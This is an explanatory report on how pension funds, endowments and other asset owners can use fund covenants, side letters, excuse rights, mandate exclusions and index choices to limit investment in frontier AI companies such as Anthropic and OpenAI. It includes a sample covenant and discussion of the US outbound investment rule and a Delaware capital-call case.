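# Fund covenants and mandate restrictions as levers over investment in frontier AI

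## How savings reach frontier AI companies

Pension funds, endowments and other large investors seldom pick every company they invest in. They hire managers, and their contracts with those managers often set limits, such as a ban on tobacco shares or a cap on how much of the money can go into one business. Investors can use the same kinds of clause to restrict investment in frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A clause's effect depends on where it applies between the saver and the company, and on how much the company needs the saver's money.

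Asset owners are institutions that hold money for others or for a purpose, including pension funds, endowments, foundations and the sovereign funds through which states invest. A pension fund's beneficiaries are the people for whom it holds money. Anyone who manages money for others may owe them a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and prudently on their behalf, but each manager in the chain owes that duty to a different party.

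### From a salary to a board

A schoolteacher in North Carolina pays part of her salary into the Teachers' and State Employees' Retirement System, which promises her a pension in return. She has no contract in which she could name companies to avoid, and no direct vote on the investments. A 2025 state law moved investment decisions from the state treasurer to the North Carolina Investment Authority, a five-member board that the treasurer chairs, according to Carolina Journal's *NC pension fund gains as Social Security insolvency concerns loom*. The retirement system still has its own trustees, and the authority's staff present results to them. In many other pension schemes, one board of trustees both oversees the scheme and decides how to invest its money.

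Whoever has the power to invest a fund's money, in this case its board, owes a fiduciary duty to the fund's members. The board can adopt a restriction in its written investment policy, which binds its own staff. An outside manager doesn't have to follow the policy unless a contract requires it, so the board has to write the restriction into each agreement it signs with a manager.

A state's investments in frontier AI companies can be small relative to its pension fund. North Carolina's treasurer, Brad Briner, has overseen state investments of roughly $250 million in Anthropic and $40 million in OpenAI, according to WFAE's *State Treasurer Brad Briner on state's investment strategy* (2026). Together they equal about 0.2 percent of the $149 billion in the state's pension fund on 30 June 2026.

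### Through a private fund

Before a company lists on a stock exchange, it raises money in funding rounds, selling new shares to a limited group of investors at a negotiated price. Pension funds often enter these rounds through a private fund. The pension fund becomes a limited partner, which supplies money, has limited liability and has little say in management. It commits a sum at the start. The general partner, the firm that runs the private fund, then chooses companies and calls for the money as it needs it. When the general partner buys new shares in a round, the pension fund's money goes to the company. Years later, often after a listing, the general partner sells the shares and passes the proceeds back to the limited partners.

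Several American pension funds came to own part of Anthropic through venture capital funds. Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that invested early, had commitments from pension plans for public employees in Orange County and Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's record IPO nets huge windfall for L.A. investors* (2026). The newspaper also cited a count by the Equable Institute, a nonprofit that studies public pensions, of at least 18 US public pension funds that held Anthropic through private investments. In such cases, the general partner chose the investment. It owes its duties to the fund and the limited partners, within the bounds set by their contract, and has no contract with the employees whose pensions are invested.

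Restrictions can appear in the fund agreement, which binds the general partner and all the limited partners, or in a side letter, which gives one limited partner terms that the others do not automatically get. Either document can contain a covenant, which is a binding promise to do something or to refrain from it. For example, a general partner might promise to put no more than 15 percent of the fund's money into any one company. An excuse right is narrower and lets one limited partner stay out of an investment that the fund still makes. A Quaker foundation whose rules forbid weapons could use one to stay out of the purchase of a drone maker while the other partners fund the deal. A covenant against buying frontier AI companies would therefore keep the fund from buying them, while an excuse right would let the fund buy them and change only whose money it uses. The limited partner has to bargain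 for either one before it signs, because afterwards the general partner can call the promised money for any deal the agreement permits.

Some asset owners are large enough to invest without a general partner. Chong reports in *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut* that GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three funding rounds in less than a year and co-led one of them. An owner that buys directly has no manager to restrain, but it can restrict itself by policy or ask the company for conditions in the share purchase contract.

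### Through listed shares

Once a company has listed, the board can invest in it through a manager that buys shares on the stock exchange for the pension fund's own account. The contract and guidelines for such an account are called a mandate. The North Carolina authority recently gave the asset manager Barings a $2.1 billion mandate: $1 billion for loans secured on commercial property in North America and Europe, $800 million for securities backed by commercial mortgages, and $300 million for customised financing. That mandate covers debt, but a mandate for shares works the same way. The client sets the kind of asset and the limits, and the manager, which owes its duty to the client, chooses investments within them.

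An exclusion is a rule against holding certain companies, identified by name or by what they do. A pension fund might instruct all its share managers not to hold any company that makes cluster munitions, and attach a list of those companies. Because each manager runs an account that belongs to the pension fund alone, no other investor has to agree.

Investors have less room to set restrictions in index funds. The manager of an index fund buys whatever the index contains, in proportion, and the index provider's rules determine the contents. A pension fund that owns units in a pooled index fund shares it with many other investors, so it cannot add its own exclusions. It can choose another index or pay for a separate account. A pension fund can therefore come to own shares in a frontier AI company without anyone there deciding to buy them. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index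 after 15 trading days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If it joined, funds that track the index would have to buy it.

Investors who buy shares in a public offering pay the company, except for any shares that existing owners sell. Swedbank's pension funds in Estonia bought this way when they obtained about €6.26 million of Anthropic shares through a Swedish asset manager, according to Äripäev's *Swedbanki pensionifondid said Anthropicu aktsiaid 6,26 miljoni euro eest* (2026). Anyone who buys on the exchange afterwards pays the seller instead. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that these later trades did not change how much Anthropic had raised. They do set the share price, however, which affects the terms on which the company can sell more shares.

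Listed shares in Anthropic also bring little control. The Tech Portal reported that the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote through a single special share, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires a company to pursue a social good as well as profit, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. That obligation gives a pension fund no power to direct the company, so the fund's main decision is whether to own the shares.

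### How frontier AI companies pay for their work

Training and running large models costs more than the specialised companies earn. OpenAI was on course to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report in The Information cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026. It had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's report on the company's filing.

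Frontier AI companies have raised much of their money in private rounds. *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* (Stephan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's March 2026 round raised $122 billion, including more than $3 billion from individuals who invested through banks. A pension fund's restrictions do not bind those individuals, or the technology companies and sovereign funds that also take part.

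Google and Meta, by contrast, develop their models inside large listed companies and can pay for the work with cash from their other businesses, mainly advertising. When a pension fund sells its Alphabet shares, another investor buys them and Google's research budget is unaffected. The listed technology companies also finance their rivals. According to The Tech Portal, Google and Amazon each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. A pension fund that excludes Anthropic by name but keeps Alphabet and Amazon therefore still has an indirect stake in Anthropic.

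Frontier AI companies also raise money through debt, some of it from suppliers. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent on that equipment, and in November bought about $1 billion of its shares, according to Zinner. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions, but then bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved the amount Anthropic could still request. Anthropic has also issued convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. A non-cash charge on these notes accounts for most of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, so the loss is a poor measure of the cash it needs. OpenAI also plans to borrow, although none of the main agencies has yet given it a credit rating, which could raise its costs, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*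 (2026). An exclusion that covers only shares would still let a pension fund's bond managers lend to either company.

The stock market is the newest source. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. That month, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration to the American securities regulator. Anthropic (2026) states that its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, under the symbol ANT, at an offer price of $83. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* calls this the first listing by a frontier AI lab. That is correct only if SpaceX, which also has a rocket and satellite business, does not count as a frontier AI lab.

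Reports of the amount raised differ because they describe different stages. The $107.3 billion figure common in the first day's coverage combines the base offering of $81.3 billion with a private sale of $26 billion in shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total rose to $119.5 billion when the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares. About $1.9 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold in the offering. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, according to Zinner. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.91 on the second.

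OpenAI is not yet publicly listed. It filed for an offering in June 2026 and planned to list that year, but now aims for the first half of 2027, Exame reported on 1 December, citing the Financial Times. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, has said he believes the company will be ready in 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI is seeking private money, and has lowered its target from $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September to up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion in December, when the round was still open. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) relayed a report on 6 November that the company had raised $11 billion, presumably as a first part of the same round.

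| Date | Company | Source of money | Amount | Valuation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Private round | $30 billion | $380 billion | Chong |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Private round | $122 billion | $852 billion | Stephan |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Private round | $65 billion | $965 billion | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | Listing | $85.7 billion | About $1.77 trillion | The Tech Portal |
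| November 2026 | Anthropic | Listing and private sale | $119.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares | Anthropic; valuation from The Tech Portal |
| Open on 1 December 2026 | OpenAI | Private round | Up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion | Exame |

Asset owners now need different contracts for the two companies. A manager with an ordinary share mandate still cannot buy OpenAI's shares, except indirectly through listed investors such as SoftBank, so a limit on OpenAI belongs mainly in fund agreements and side letters. For a while, a limit on Anthropic belongs both there and in share mandates. Most of Anthropic's earlier investors cannot sell for up to 180 days, and the largest for up to a year, so a pension fund can hold the company through an old private fund and a new index fund at the same time.

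### Three aims of a restriction

An asset owner may want to protect its portfolio because it fears that AI companies are overpriced or that too much of its money is in one industry. Such worries were common when Anthropic listed. The Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 percent since early October amid talk of an AI bubble, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). North Carolina's investment chief had already told trustees in July that the state's investment authority was starting to "take some money off the table" after the rise in American shares. A cap on holdings in any one company or sector helps protect the portfolio, and it works if it improves the balance of risk and return, even if it has no effect on the AI company.

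Another owner may believe that a company is doing something wrong and not want to take part or profit. An excuse right can be enough for that owner, even if another investor takes up every share it declines. Whether the owner has achieved its aim depends on what it holds, including indirectly through Alphabet or an index fund.

The most demanding aim is to change what companies do, such as making them test a model for longer before release or stop training a larger one. To do this, a restriction has to make capital scarcer or more expensive, attach conditions to it, or draw public attention to the company's conduct. If other investors step in on the same terms, the financial pressure disappears. Hindustan Times reported that orders for Anthropic's offering came to nearly seven times the shares available, so other investors would have bought any shares that a pension fund declined. OpenAI's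 autumn round looks more exposed, because a large investor that refused or set conditions might have been harder to replace. Stephan reports that one adviser to wealthy individuals said none of his clients had shown interest.

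## What a private fund agreement can forbid, and what each clause does

Limited partners can stop a private fund from buying a frontier AI company, cap the amount it invests, or keep only their own money out. These limits differ in how many investors must agree to them and in whether the company ends up with less money. Most of them appear in a model fund agreement published by the Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA 2020), which represents investors in private funds. The model is a starting point for a Delaware buyout fund, which buys control of companies. Venture capital funds usually take minority stakes, but the clauses work much the same way. Many of the model's percentages are suggestions or blanks for the parties to negotiate, and because an investors' group wrote it, a manager may offer investors less.

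### Limits on the whole fund

The model agreement attaches an investment policy as a schedule, and the general partner may make only investments consistent with it. A ban on frontier AI companies would go there or among the investment restrictions in the body of the agreement. While the fund is raising money, the general partner and every investor that signs must accept the wording. Once the fund is running, a change needs the consent of the general partner and of limited partners with 90 percent of the commitments, so a pension fund that proposes an AI ban two years later will rarely get it. The same threshold protects an existing ban, since limited partners with just over 10 percent of the commitments can block its removal.

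The model also has blanks for the largest share of commitments that the fund may invest in one company, in a group of affiliated companies, and in one industry. These concentration caps limit the money invested, not the value of the stake. A $1 billion fund with a 5 percent cap could put $50 million into an AI company, and the stake could grow to $500 million without a breach. An owner worried about having too much of its portfolio in AI would need a different clause, such as a duty to sell part of a holding once it passes a certain value.

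Caps are also easier to lift than a ban. The general partner can exceed one if it first gets written consent from the fund's advisory committee, whose three to seven members are chosen by the fund manager from among the limited partners' representatives. The committee decides by majority, and each member has one vote regardless of how much their investor has committed. On a three-member committee, two people could let the fund put more than its cap into a frontier AI company. Members owe no duty to the other limited partners and may consider only the interests of the investor they represent. The committee cannot waive the investment policy this way, so an owner that wants a firm limit should put it in that policy.

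The general partner also needs the committee's consent for any deal that involves a conflict of interest, such as buying AI shares for the fund from one of the manager's own partners. The same applies to buying listed securities, with a few exceptions. The fund may take part in the public offering of a company it already owns, keep listed shares it receives when it sells a company, and put up to 10 percent of commitments into certain privately negotiated purchases from listed companies. A fund on these terms would need the committee's consent to buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq.

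### Terms for one investor

A limited partner that cannot persuade the others can ask for a side letter. The general partner can grant one without their approval, normally when the investor joins. The law firm Cooley, in a primer on side letters, says that accommodations for one investor usually belong in a side letter and restrictions on the whole fund usually belong in the fund agreement. It considers a side letter usually unacceptable if it bars the whole fund from a category of investment, because of the contract, the manager's duties to the other investors, or both. A pension fund can therefore reasonably use a side letter to ask for its own exemption from AI investments, but not for a fund-wide ban on them.

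A most-favoured-nation clause lets an investor claim better terms that another investor has received, so one investor's terms can spread to others. Typically, the manager circulates the terms after fundraising ends and gives eligible investors about 30 days to choose. Cooley explains that an investor can often choose only from terms granted to investors with commitments no larger than its own. A small foundation might therefore be unable to claim a restriction won by a large pension fund. The ILPA model has no size test, but it excludes excuse rights and any right that reflects an investor's own policy. If a pension fund opts out of AI, the other partners cannot claim the same right, and they learn of the opt-out only because the contract requires the general partner to tell them. The American securities regulator adopted rules on preferential terms in 2023, but a federal appeals court struck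 them down the next year.

A limited partner can use the excuse right only if it has a written policy and, by the time it joined, the general partner had agreed in writing that a breach of that policy would justify an excuse. The policy must still be in force when the investment comes up. A university endowment that joined a fund in 2024 and adopted an AI policy in 2026 could not use the policy to stay out of a deal in 2027.

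To request money for an investment, the general partner sends a notice naming the company at least ten business days before payment is due. The limited partner has five business days to reply with a certificate from one of its executives stating that the investment would probably breach the policy. If the limited partner has already paid, the fund returns the money within ten business days. The excused partner has no share in the investment's profits or losses and stays out of later rounds in the same company. If the general partner wrongly refuses the excuse, it breaches the agreement, and the limited partner can ask a court to enforce its right to be excused.

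### Who pays when a partner opts out

Suppose a fund with $1 billion of commitments, none of them yet called, decides to put $100 million into a frontier AI company. A pension fund with 5 percent of the commitments would owe $5 million, but it uses its excuse right. The general partner calls the missing $5 million from the other partners, so the company still receives $100 million, and a partner with 10 percent of the commitments pays about $10.53 million instead of $10 million.

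The general partner can also still use the pension fund's $5 million for other deals. Under the model, each partner's share of a call depends on how much of its commitment is left. The pension fund has paid nothing, so its share of the next call rises from 5 percent to about 5.6 percent. If the fund next puts $100 million into a company that builds data centres for the same AI company, the pension fund will pay about $5.6 million of that.

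A cap of 5 percent of commitments would limit the fund to $50 million of the same investment, whichever of its investors supplied the money. The company would have to find the other $50 million elsewhere, and the general partner could help. The model agreement allows the manager to offer co-investments, in which limited partners or outsiders buy into a company alongside the fund, and the cap does not count their money. An owner that wants to limit the manager's total support for a company has to extend the cap to co-investments and any parallel funds.

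Excuse rights reduce the investment only if enough partners use them. Under the model agreement's suggested cap, the general partner may ask each remaining partner for up to an extra 50 percent of its original contribution, but never for more than the partner has left to pay. It is unclear whether "original contribution" means the partner's share of this one call or everything it has paid so far. On the narrower reading, if partners with half the commitments opt out of a $100 million call, the others owe $50 million and the general partner can ask them for up to $25 million more, so the company receives at most $75 million.

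The table applies the narrower reading to a planned investment of $100 million, with no co-investors.

| Limit | Original share of the partners who stay in | Most the general partner can add | Company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners with 5% opt out | $95 million | $47.5 million | $100 million |
| Partners with one third opt out | $66.7 million | $33.3 million | $100 million |
| Partners with half opt out | $50 million | $25 million | $75 million |
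| Partners with three quarters opt out | $25 million | $12.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Fund-wide cap of 5% | Not applicable | Not applicable | $50 million |

More generally, if partners with a share *x* of the commitments opt out of an investment of size *I*, the fund can raise at most 1.5 × (1 − *x*) × *I*. That falls below *I* only when *x* is more than one third. Up to that point, excuse rights change who owns the stake but not how much the company receives, unless the general partner drops the deal. The model allows this, and a manager might prefer it to asking the other investors for more.

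### Detecting and punishing a breach

A limited partner can enforce a restriction only if it knows what the fund owns. Each capital call notice names the company, but it can arrive after the purchase because the model agreement lets the fund borrow for up to six months to pay for an investment before it calls the partners' money. A limited partner with an AI policy should therefore ask for notice before the fund signs any deal the policy covers. The general partner must also report its own serious misconduct immediately and include the minutes of advisory committee meetings in its quarterly reports.

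Confidentiality terms may keep the limited partner from using this information in public. The model lists facts that a limited partner may always disclose, including its commitment, its fees and the value of its interest, but the list omits the names of the companies in the fund. A pension fund that wants to draw attention to an AI company's conduct should therefore negotiate the right to name it. The general partner can also withhold information from a public pension fund if the fund might have to release it under public-records laws.

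If the general partner buys a company that the agreement forbids, limited partners can sue for damages. Under the model, a general partner that breaches the agreement loses its usual protection from liability. But damages compensate for a loss, and a forbidden AI investment may make a large profit. Removal is a more serious threat. After a material breach of the fund agreement or of a side letter, limited partners with more than half the commitments can remove the general partner, which then loses its fees and its share of future profits. If the agreement includes an optional phrase from the model, a court must confirm the breach first. Removal does not require the new general partner to sell the AI shares.

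Limited partners can also act without proving a breach. Those with 75 percent of the commitments can remove the general partner at any time, although it then keeps some or all of its profit share on existing investments. Partners can also suspend new investments if enough of them agree, but the model agreement leaves the required share blank. If the partners do not settle the matter within about 90 days, the suspension becomes permanent. Both steps affect every company the fund might have bought, so investors are unlikely to use them over a single AI deal. A limited partner's limited liability depends on not taking part in control of the fund, and the model agreement provides that using these rights does not count as doing so.

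### A sample covenant

The following draft of a fund-wide covenant deals with several of these weaknesses in its own text and leaves the definition of the target open.

> 1. The Fund shall not acquire an Interest in a Restricted AI Company or provide it with money in any other form. The Advisory Committee may not waive this covenant.
>
> 2. "Interest" means any share, loan, convertible note, option or other right whose value depends mainly on a Restricted AI Company. It includes rights that the Fund holds through another entity and rights that it buys from an existing holder.
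>
> 3. Before the Fund invests in any company that develops AI models, the General Partner shall make reasonable inquiries and give the Limited Partners ten business days' notice.
>
> 4. If a company in which the Fund has invested becomes a Restricted AI Company, the Fund shall not provide it with more money and shall sell its Interest within 24 months of the date on which it may lawfully do so.
>
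> 5. If the Fund breaches this covenant, the General Partner shall sell the Interest as soon as it lawfully can and shall give up its share of any profit on it.

The fifth paragraph addresses the problem with damages. A general partner commonly receives 20 percent of a fund's profits (the model's suggested figure), so it would have a strong incentive to make a forbidden investment that it expected to succeed. Having to give up its share removes that incentive.

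A list of names is the simplest way to define a Restricted AI Company. If the list contains OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the general partner can check a deal quickly, and nobody can dispute the result. But a private fund often runs for ten years or more, during which companies merge, change their names and lose staff who start competitors. A list that named only xAI would let the fund buy its owner, SpaceX. Extending the list to owners would fix this, but would also bar the fund from SpaceX's rocket and satellite business. The list also has to be kept up to date. If that takes an amendment, partners with 90 percent of the commitments must agree to each new name. If one investor can add names as it likes, few general partners will sign. The parties could instead adopt a list kept by an outside body and let the general partner object to additions.

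The second approach uses training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model. The covenant might cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values in the model, by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

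6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This company would be over the threshold. The test covers new companies once they cross the threshold, without an amendment, but the general partner can apply it only if it knows both figures, and many developers keep them secret. A fixed number also becomes less useful over time. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary companies will pass 10^25, while better training methods may let a company build a very capable model with less computation. The test also misses companies that have not trained anything yet, such as a laboratory that has just raised its first $1 billion and plans to spend it on a model far above the threshold. The definition should therefore include companies that plan to cross it.

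The third approach would let the fund invest in a frontier AI company only if an independent auditor had confirmed, within the past year, that the company follows a published safety framework. Such a framework sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Only this approach gives the company a way to become eligible, so it suits an owner that wants to change what companies do. It is also the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a company could publish a weak framework and pass an audit against it, or choose an auditor that depends on it for income. The covenant would have to state what the framework must contain, who may audit it and what counts as a failure. A fund with a small stake cannot force the company to hand over the audit report, so the general partner would have to secure access in the share purchase contract.

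A covenant can combine the three. A list would name the companies the parties already have in mind, a compute threshold would add new ones, and an audit would release any company that met the condition. The general partner would still need to know quickly, before it bids, whether the covenant bars the investment, so the covenant should let it rely on an auditor's certificate.

### Routes around the covenant

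Even a careful definition leaves open how to treat affiliates. Under the model, two companies are affiliates when one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Google and Amazon each have a large stake in Anthropic, but neither controls it, so a covenant that covers Anthropic and its affiliates does not cover them. A covenant could also count minority stakes above a certain size. A 10 percent threshold might bar investment in some of the world's largest listed companies, which would matter far more to an index investor than to a buyout fund.

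Follow-on rounds are a problem when a fund already owns shares in a company that later becomes a frontier AI developer. Managers often want to invest again so that new share issues don't shrink their stake. The model agreement allows some follow-on investments for 18 months after the fund stops making new investments. A covenant that refers only to new companies would permit all of these follow-on investments.

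Investors use special purpose vehicles, which are entities set up to hold a single asset, to get into crowded AI funding rounds. A fund that owns part of such a vehicle might claim that it owns no shares in the AI company, so the sample covenant also counts rights held through another entity. The model agreement also bars the fund from investing in vehicles that charge a fee or take a share of profits, unless the advisory committee agrees.

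Whether an owner should ban secondary purchases depends on its aim. When a fund buys OpenAI shares from a former employee, OpenAI gets no money. An owner that wants to deny the company capital could therefore allow such deals, although they help staff cash in their shares and so make it easier for the company to recruit. An owner that does not want to profit from the company would ban them, and should also refuse to accept AI shares directly. A fund that invested in Anthropic before its listing may hand the shares to its partners once they are free to trade. The model agreement lets a limited partner decline the shares and have the general partner sell them on its behalf.

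Suppliers are the hardest companies to write a rule for. Broadcom has financed Anthropic's computing equipment, and a fund that bought a small chip designer or data centre operator might support frontier AI as directly as one that bought shares in a developer. But a rule against all AI suppliers would exclude power companies, builders and most of the semiconductor industry. A narrower rule could cover only companies that lend to frontier AI developers or get more than half their revenue from them. The general partner would need the supplier's customer list to apply it.

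### A precedent in American law

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, 31 CFR Part 850, already combines a compute threshold with an investor's assurance. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It prohibits some American investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and requires investors to report others. It also applies to a limited partner that joins a foreign fund knowing that the fund will probably invest in those fields in China, if the fund then makes a covered investment.

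The rule makes an exception for a limited partner whose commitment is no more than $2 million, and for one of any size with a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use its capital for a transaction the rule would restrict. The second exception works like an excuse right, because the foreign fund can still buy the Chinese company with other partners' money. It is a useful precedent for drafting because it relies on a manager being able to keep one partner's capital out of a defined class of AI companies, but it is not evidence that those companies receive less money.

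For AI, the rule prohibits investment in a company that develops systems for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, whatever the model's size. It also prohibits investment in a company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The investor must report other deals if the company's model is trained with more than 10^23 operations.

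Two other features of the rule would improve a private covenant. The rule holds investors responsible for what they could have learned through a reasonable and diligent inquiry, so they cannot escape it by declining to ask how much compute a company used. It also covers parent companies that derive more than half their revenue, profit, capital spending or operating costs from the restricted business, so a company that owns a small AI developer would remain eligible until the developer accounted for more than half of any one of these. But a private covenant cannot copy the rule's enforcement, because a limited partner has only its contract and lacks the Treasury's power to impose penalties and order an investor to sell.

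In December 2025, Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act extends the programme to more countries, including Russia and Iran, and adds hypersonic weapons technology. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations. A covenant that uses the current thresholds should therefore include them in full, because a covenant that only refers to the rule will change in meaning whenever American policy towards China changes.

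### Refusing to pay

A limited partner with no excuse right might refuse to pay for an AI investment. Under the model agreement, it is in default if it still has not paid five business days after a formal notice. It owes interest, at a suggested 10 percent a year, and loses its votes and any seat on the advisory committee. The general partner can withhold the defaulter's distributions, sell its stake in the fund at a steep discount, or take the stake away entirely.

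Suppose the pension fund with a $50 million commitment has paid in $30 million and its interest is now worth $45 million. It refuses to pay its $5 million share of a $100 million investment in an AI company. The general partner could sell the interest for $15 million, half the lower of the amount paid in and the current value, or give it to the other partners for nothing. It could also call the missing $5 million from them, subject to the same 50 percent limit as for excuses. The pension fund might lose its $45 million interest, and the AI company would still receive the full $100 million.

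The general partner can also sue for unpaid contributions. McCormick (2025), in *ATP III GP, Ltd. v. Rigmora Biotech Investor One LP*, ordered two limited partners to pay nearly $97 million that they had refused to contribute. McCormick heads the Delaware Court of Chancery, which handles many American business disputes. The two partners, together called Rigmora, belong to the family trust of the businessman Dmitry Rybolovlev and had supplied about 98 percent of the money in a biotechnology fund. The general partner could call capital for the fund's expenses, taxes and management fee without Rigmora's approval, but it could invest in a project only if Rigmora approved both the project and its budget in writing.

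Rigmora's management changed in late 2024, and its new investment chief wanted to cut spending on biotechnology. In May 2025, he told the general partner that several early-stage companies had no path to commercial success and that Rigmora had no remaining obligation to pay. The general partner then called about $101 million for ten companies and the fund's expenses, and Rigmora paid none of it. By the time of the trial, the companies had dismissed about 70 percent of their staff.

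Rigmora argued first that it had already paid more than it had promised. The court found that Rigmora's figures counted about $390 million twice, after the parties moved existing investments between pools of the fund. Rigmora had promised $2.425 billion and paid about $2.3 billion, which left enough unpaid to cover the calls. The court also found no evidence that the general partner acted in bad faith.

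Rigmora's next argument matters most for an AI restriction. Rigmora claimed it owed money only if the companies met scientific milestones described in the general partner's investment memoranda. McCormick found no evidence that anyone had meant the milestones as conditions of payment. The parties had never negotiated them, and Rigmora had shown no interest in them for nearly thirteen years. A pension fund would probably have the same difficulty if it relied on a manager's presentation about an AI company's safety testing. For payment to depend on an audit, the fund agreement or a side letter has to make the audit a condition.

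Rigmora did avoid one capital call, for $4 million to a company called Replicate. An amendment to the agreement made any new budget for Replicate depend on Rigmora first receiving at least $300 million from a sale or financing of certain royalty rights. Rigmora had not received that money. The general partner argued that this outcome made little sense because the company urgently needed cash, but the court applied the text as written.

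The general partner won an order for payment, not merely damages, partly because the agreement stated that nobody could accurately estimate the harm from a default. The court also considered that Rigmora could afford to pay, that the companies might not survive, and that the public had an interest in their medical research. A frontier AI company with dozens of other investors would find it harder to claim that one missed payment threatened its existence. In an ordinary fund, the general partner might not need such an order because it could call the money from other partners, which was impossible here with a 98 percent investor.

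The decision has limited authority elsewhere. Cayman Islands law governed the contract, and a related case was under way there. A Cayman court had temporarily barred the general partner from imposing the agreement's default penalties over these calls, and McCormick did not decide whether the general partner could impose them.

Rigmora also kept its right to reject new budgets. The general partner asked the court to hold that Rigmora had to use this right honestly, rationally and in good faith, although the contract imposed no such duty. The court refused. Both sides were sophisticated, and an investor that supplied nearly all the money had good reason to keep full control over future spending. A limited partner that wanted to judge each AI investment on its merits could use the same kind of right, but an investor with 5 percent of the commitments has little chance of getting one.

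## Restrictions in mandates for listed shares and index funds

A pension fund that bars frontier AI companies from its own account of listed shares can dismiss a manager that breaks the rule. The main obstacle to such a ban is that a few technology companies now make up so much of the stock market that a portfolio without them may earn a very different return than the market.

### What a mandate tells the manager

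The guidelines in a mandate set out the permitted assets, any exclusion list, how much the manager may put into one company, and the index used as a benchmark for the manager's results. The client can normally change the guidelines by written notice, so an endowment that adopts an AI policy in 2026 can apply it to its share managers within weeks. In a private fund on the ILPA terms, the same change would need approval from partners holding 90 percent of the commitments.

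The manager's staff load the list into the software that handles orders. When someone tries to buy a share, the software blocks the order if the share's code is on the list. The manager usually also checks the whole portfolio after the market closes, and the custodian, the bank that holds the shares for the client, may run its own check. These later checks catch shares that arrive without an order, for example through a merger. Guidelines commonly give the manager some time to sell them.

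Because the software works from codes, somebody has to keep the list of codes complete. Alphabet has two listed share classes and many bonds, each with its own code. Anthropic had no listed shares before November 2026, so a list of share codes drawn up in 2025 would have let a manager buy its shares once they were listed, unless the owner or a data supplier had updated the list. Index futures are another gap, because a manager that buys S&P 500 futures gives its client the return of every company in the index, including the excluded ones. The guidelines should therefore specify whether the manager may use index futures.

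If a manager buys an excluded share by mistake, the contract commonly requires the manager to sell it and compensate the client for any loss. The client keeps any gain, so the manager can't profit from the breach, whereas a general partner might. The client can usually also end the contract at short notice and without giving a reason. Because the client already owns the shares, it can move them to a new manager without selling them.

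The benchmark should exclude the same companies as the mandate's exclusion list. If a client bans Alphabet but judges the manager against an index that contains it, the manager will fall behind whenever Alphabet does well, and may buy similar companies to catch up. With a matching benchmark, the client can see how much of any shortfall comes from its own ban and how much from the manager's choices.

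### Leaving a pooled index fund

An investor who objects to Anthropic but holds a pooled index fund has to sell the units and buy something else. For about a year after Anthropic lists, that could be a fund that tracks a different index. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) estimated that its fund for the whole American market would add Anthropic after the fifth day of trading, while its S&P 500 fund, which tracks about 500 large American companies, would wait roughly 12 months. The S&P 500 fund still owns Alphabet and Amazon, and through them an indirect stake in Anthropic. Some investors also pair an S&P 500 fund with one that holds the rest of the market. Vanguard expected its rest-of-market fund to start with 0.65 to 1.3 percent of its money in Anthropic, around ten times the share in its whole-market fund.

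A ready-made ethical fund may not help either, because such funds usually screen out products like tobacco and weapons, and large technology companies often pass these screens. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), which publishes the S&P 500, notes that a company in its broad-market indices may become eligible for the sustainability indices it derives from them.

A large owner can commission a custom index. It gives the index provider a list of companies to exclude or a rule for identifying them, the provider recalculates the index without those companies, and a manager tracks the result in a separate account. The owner pays for the licence and the account, so it needs to invest enough to make the arrangement worthwhile. Smaller owners could share a new pooled fund, but they would have to agree on one definition of a frontier AI company. The instructions also have to cover new listings. If the provider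 reviews the exclusions once a year, a company that enters the parent index within days of listing could stay in the custom index for months.

### How a newly listed company enters an index

To keep matching the index, fund managers mostly buy a new company's shares near the close of trading on the day before it joins, and sell a little of every other holding to pay for them.

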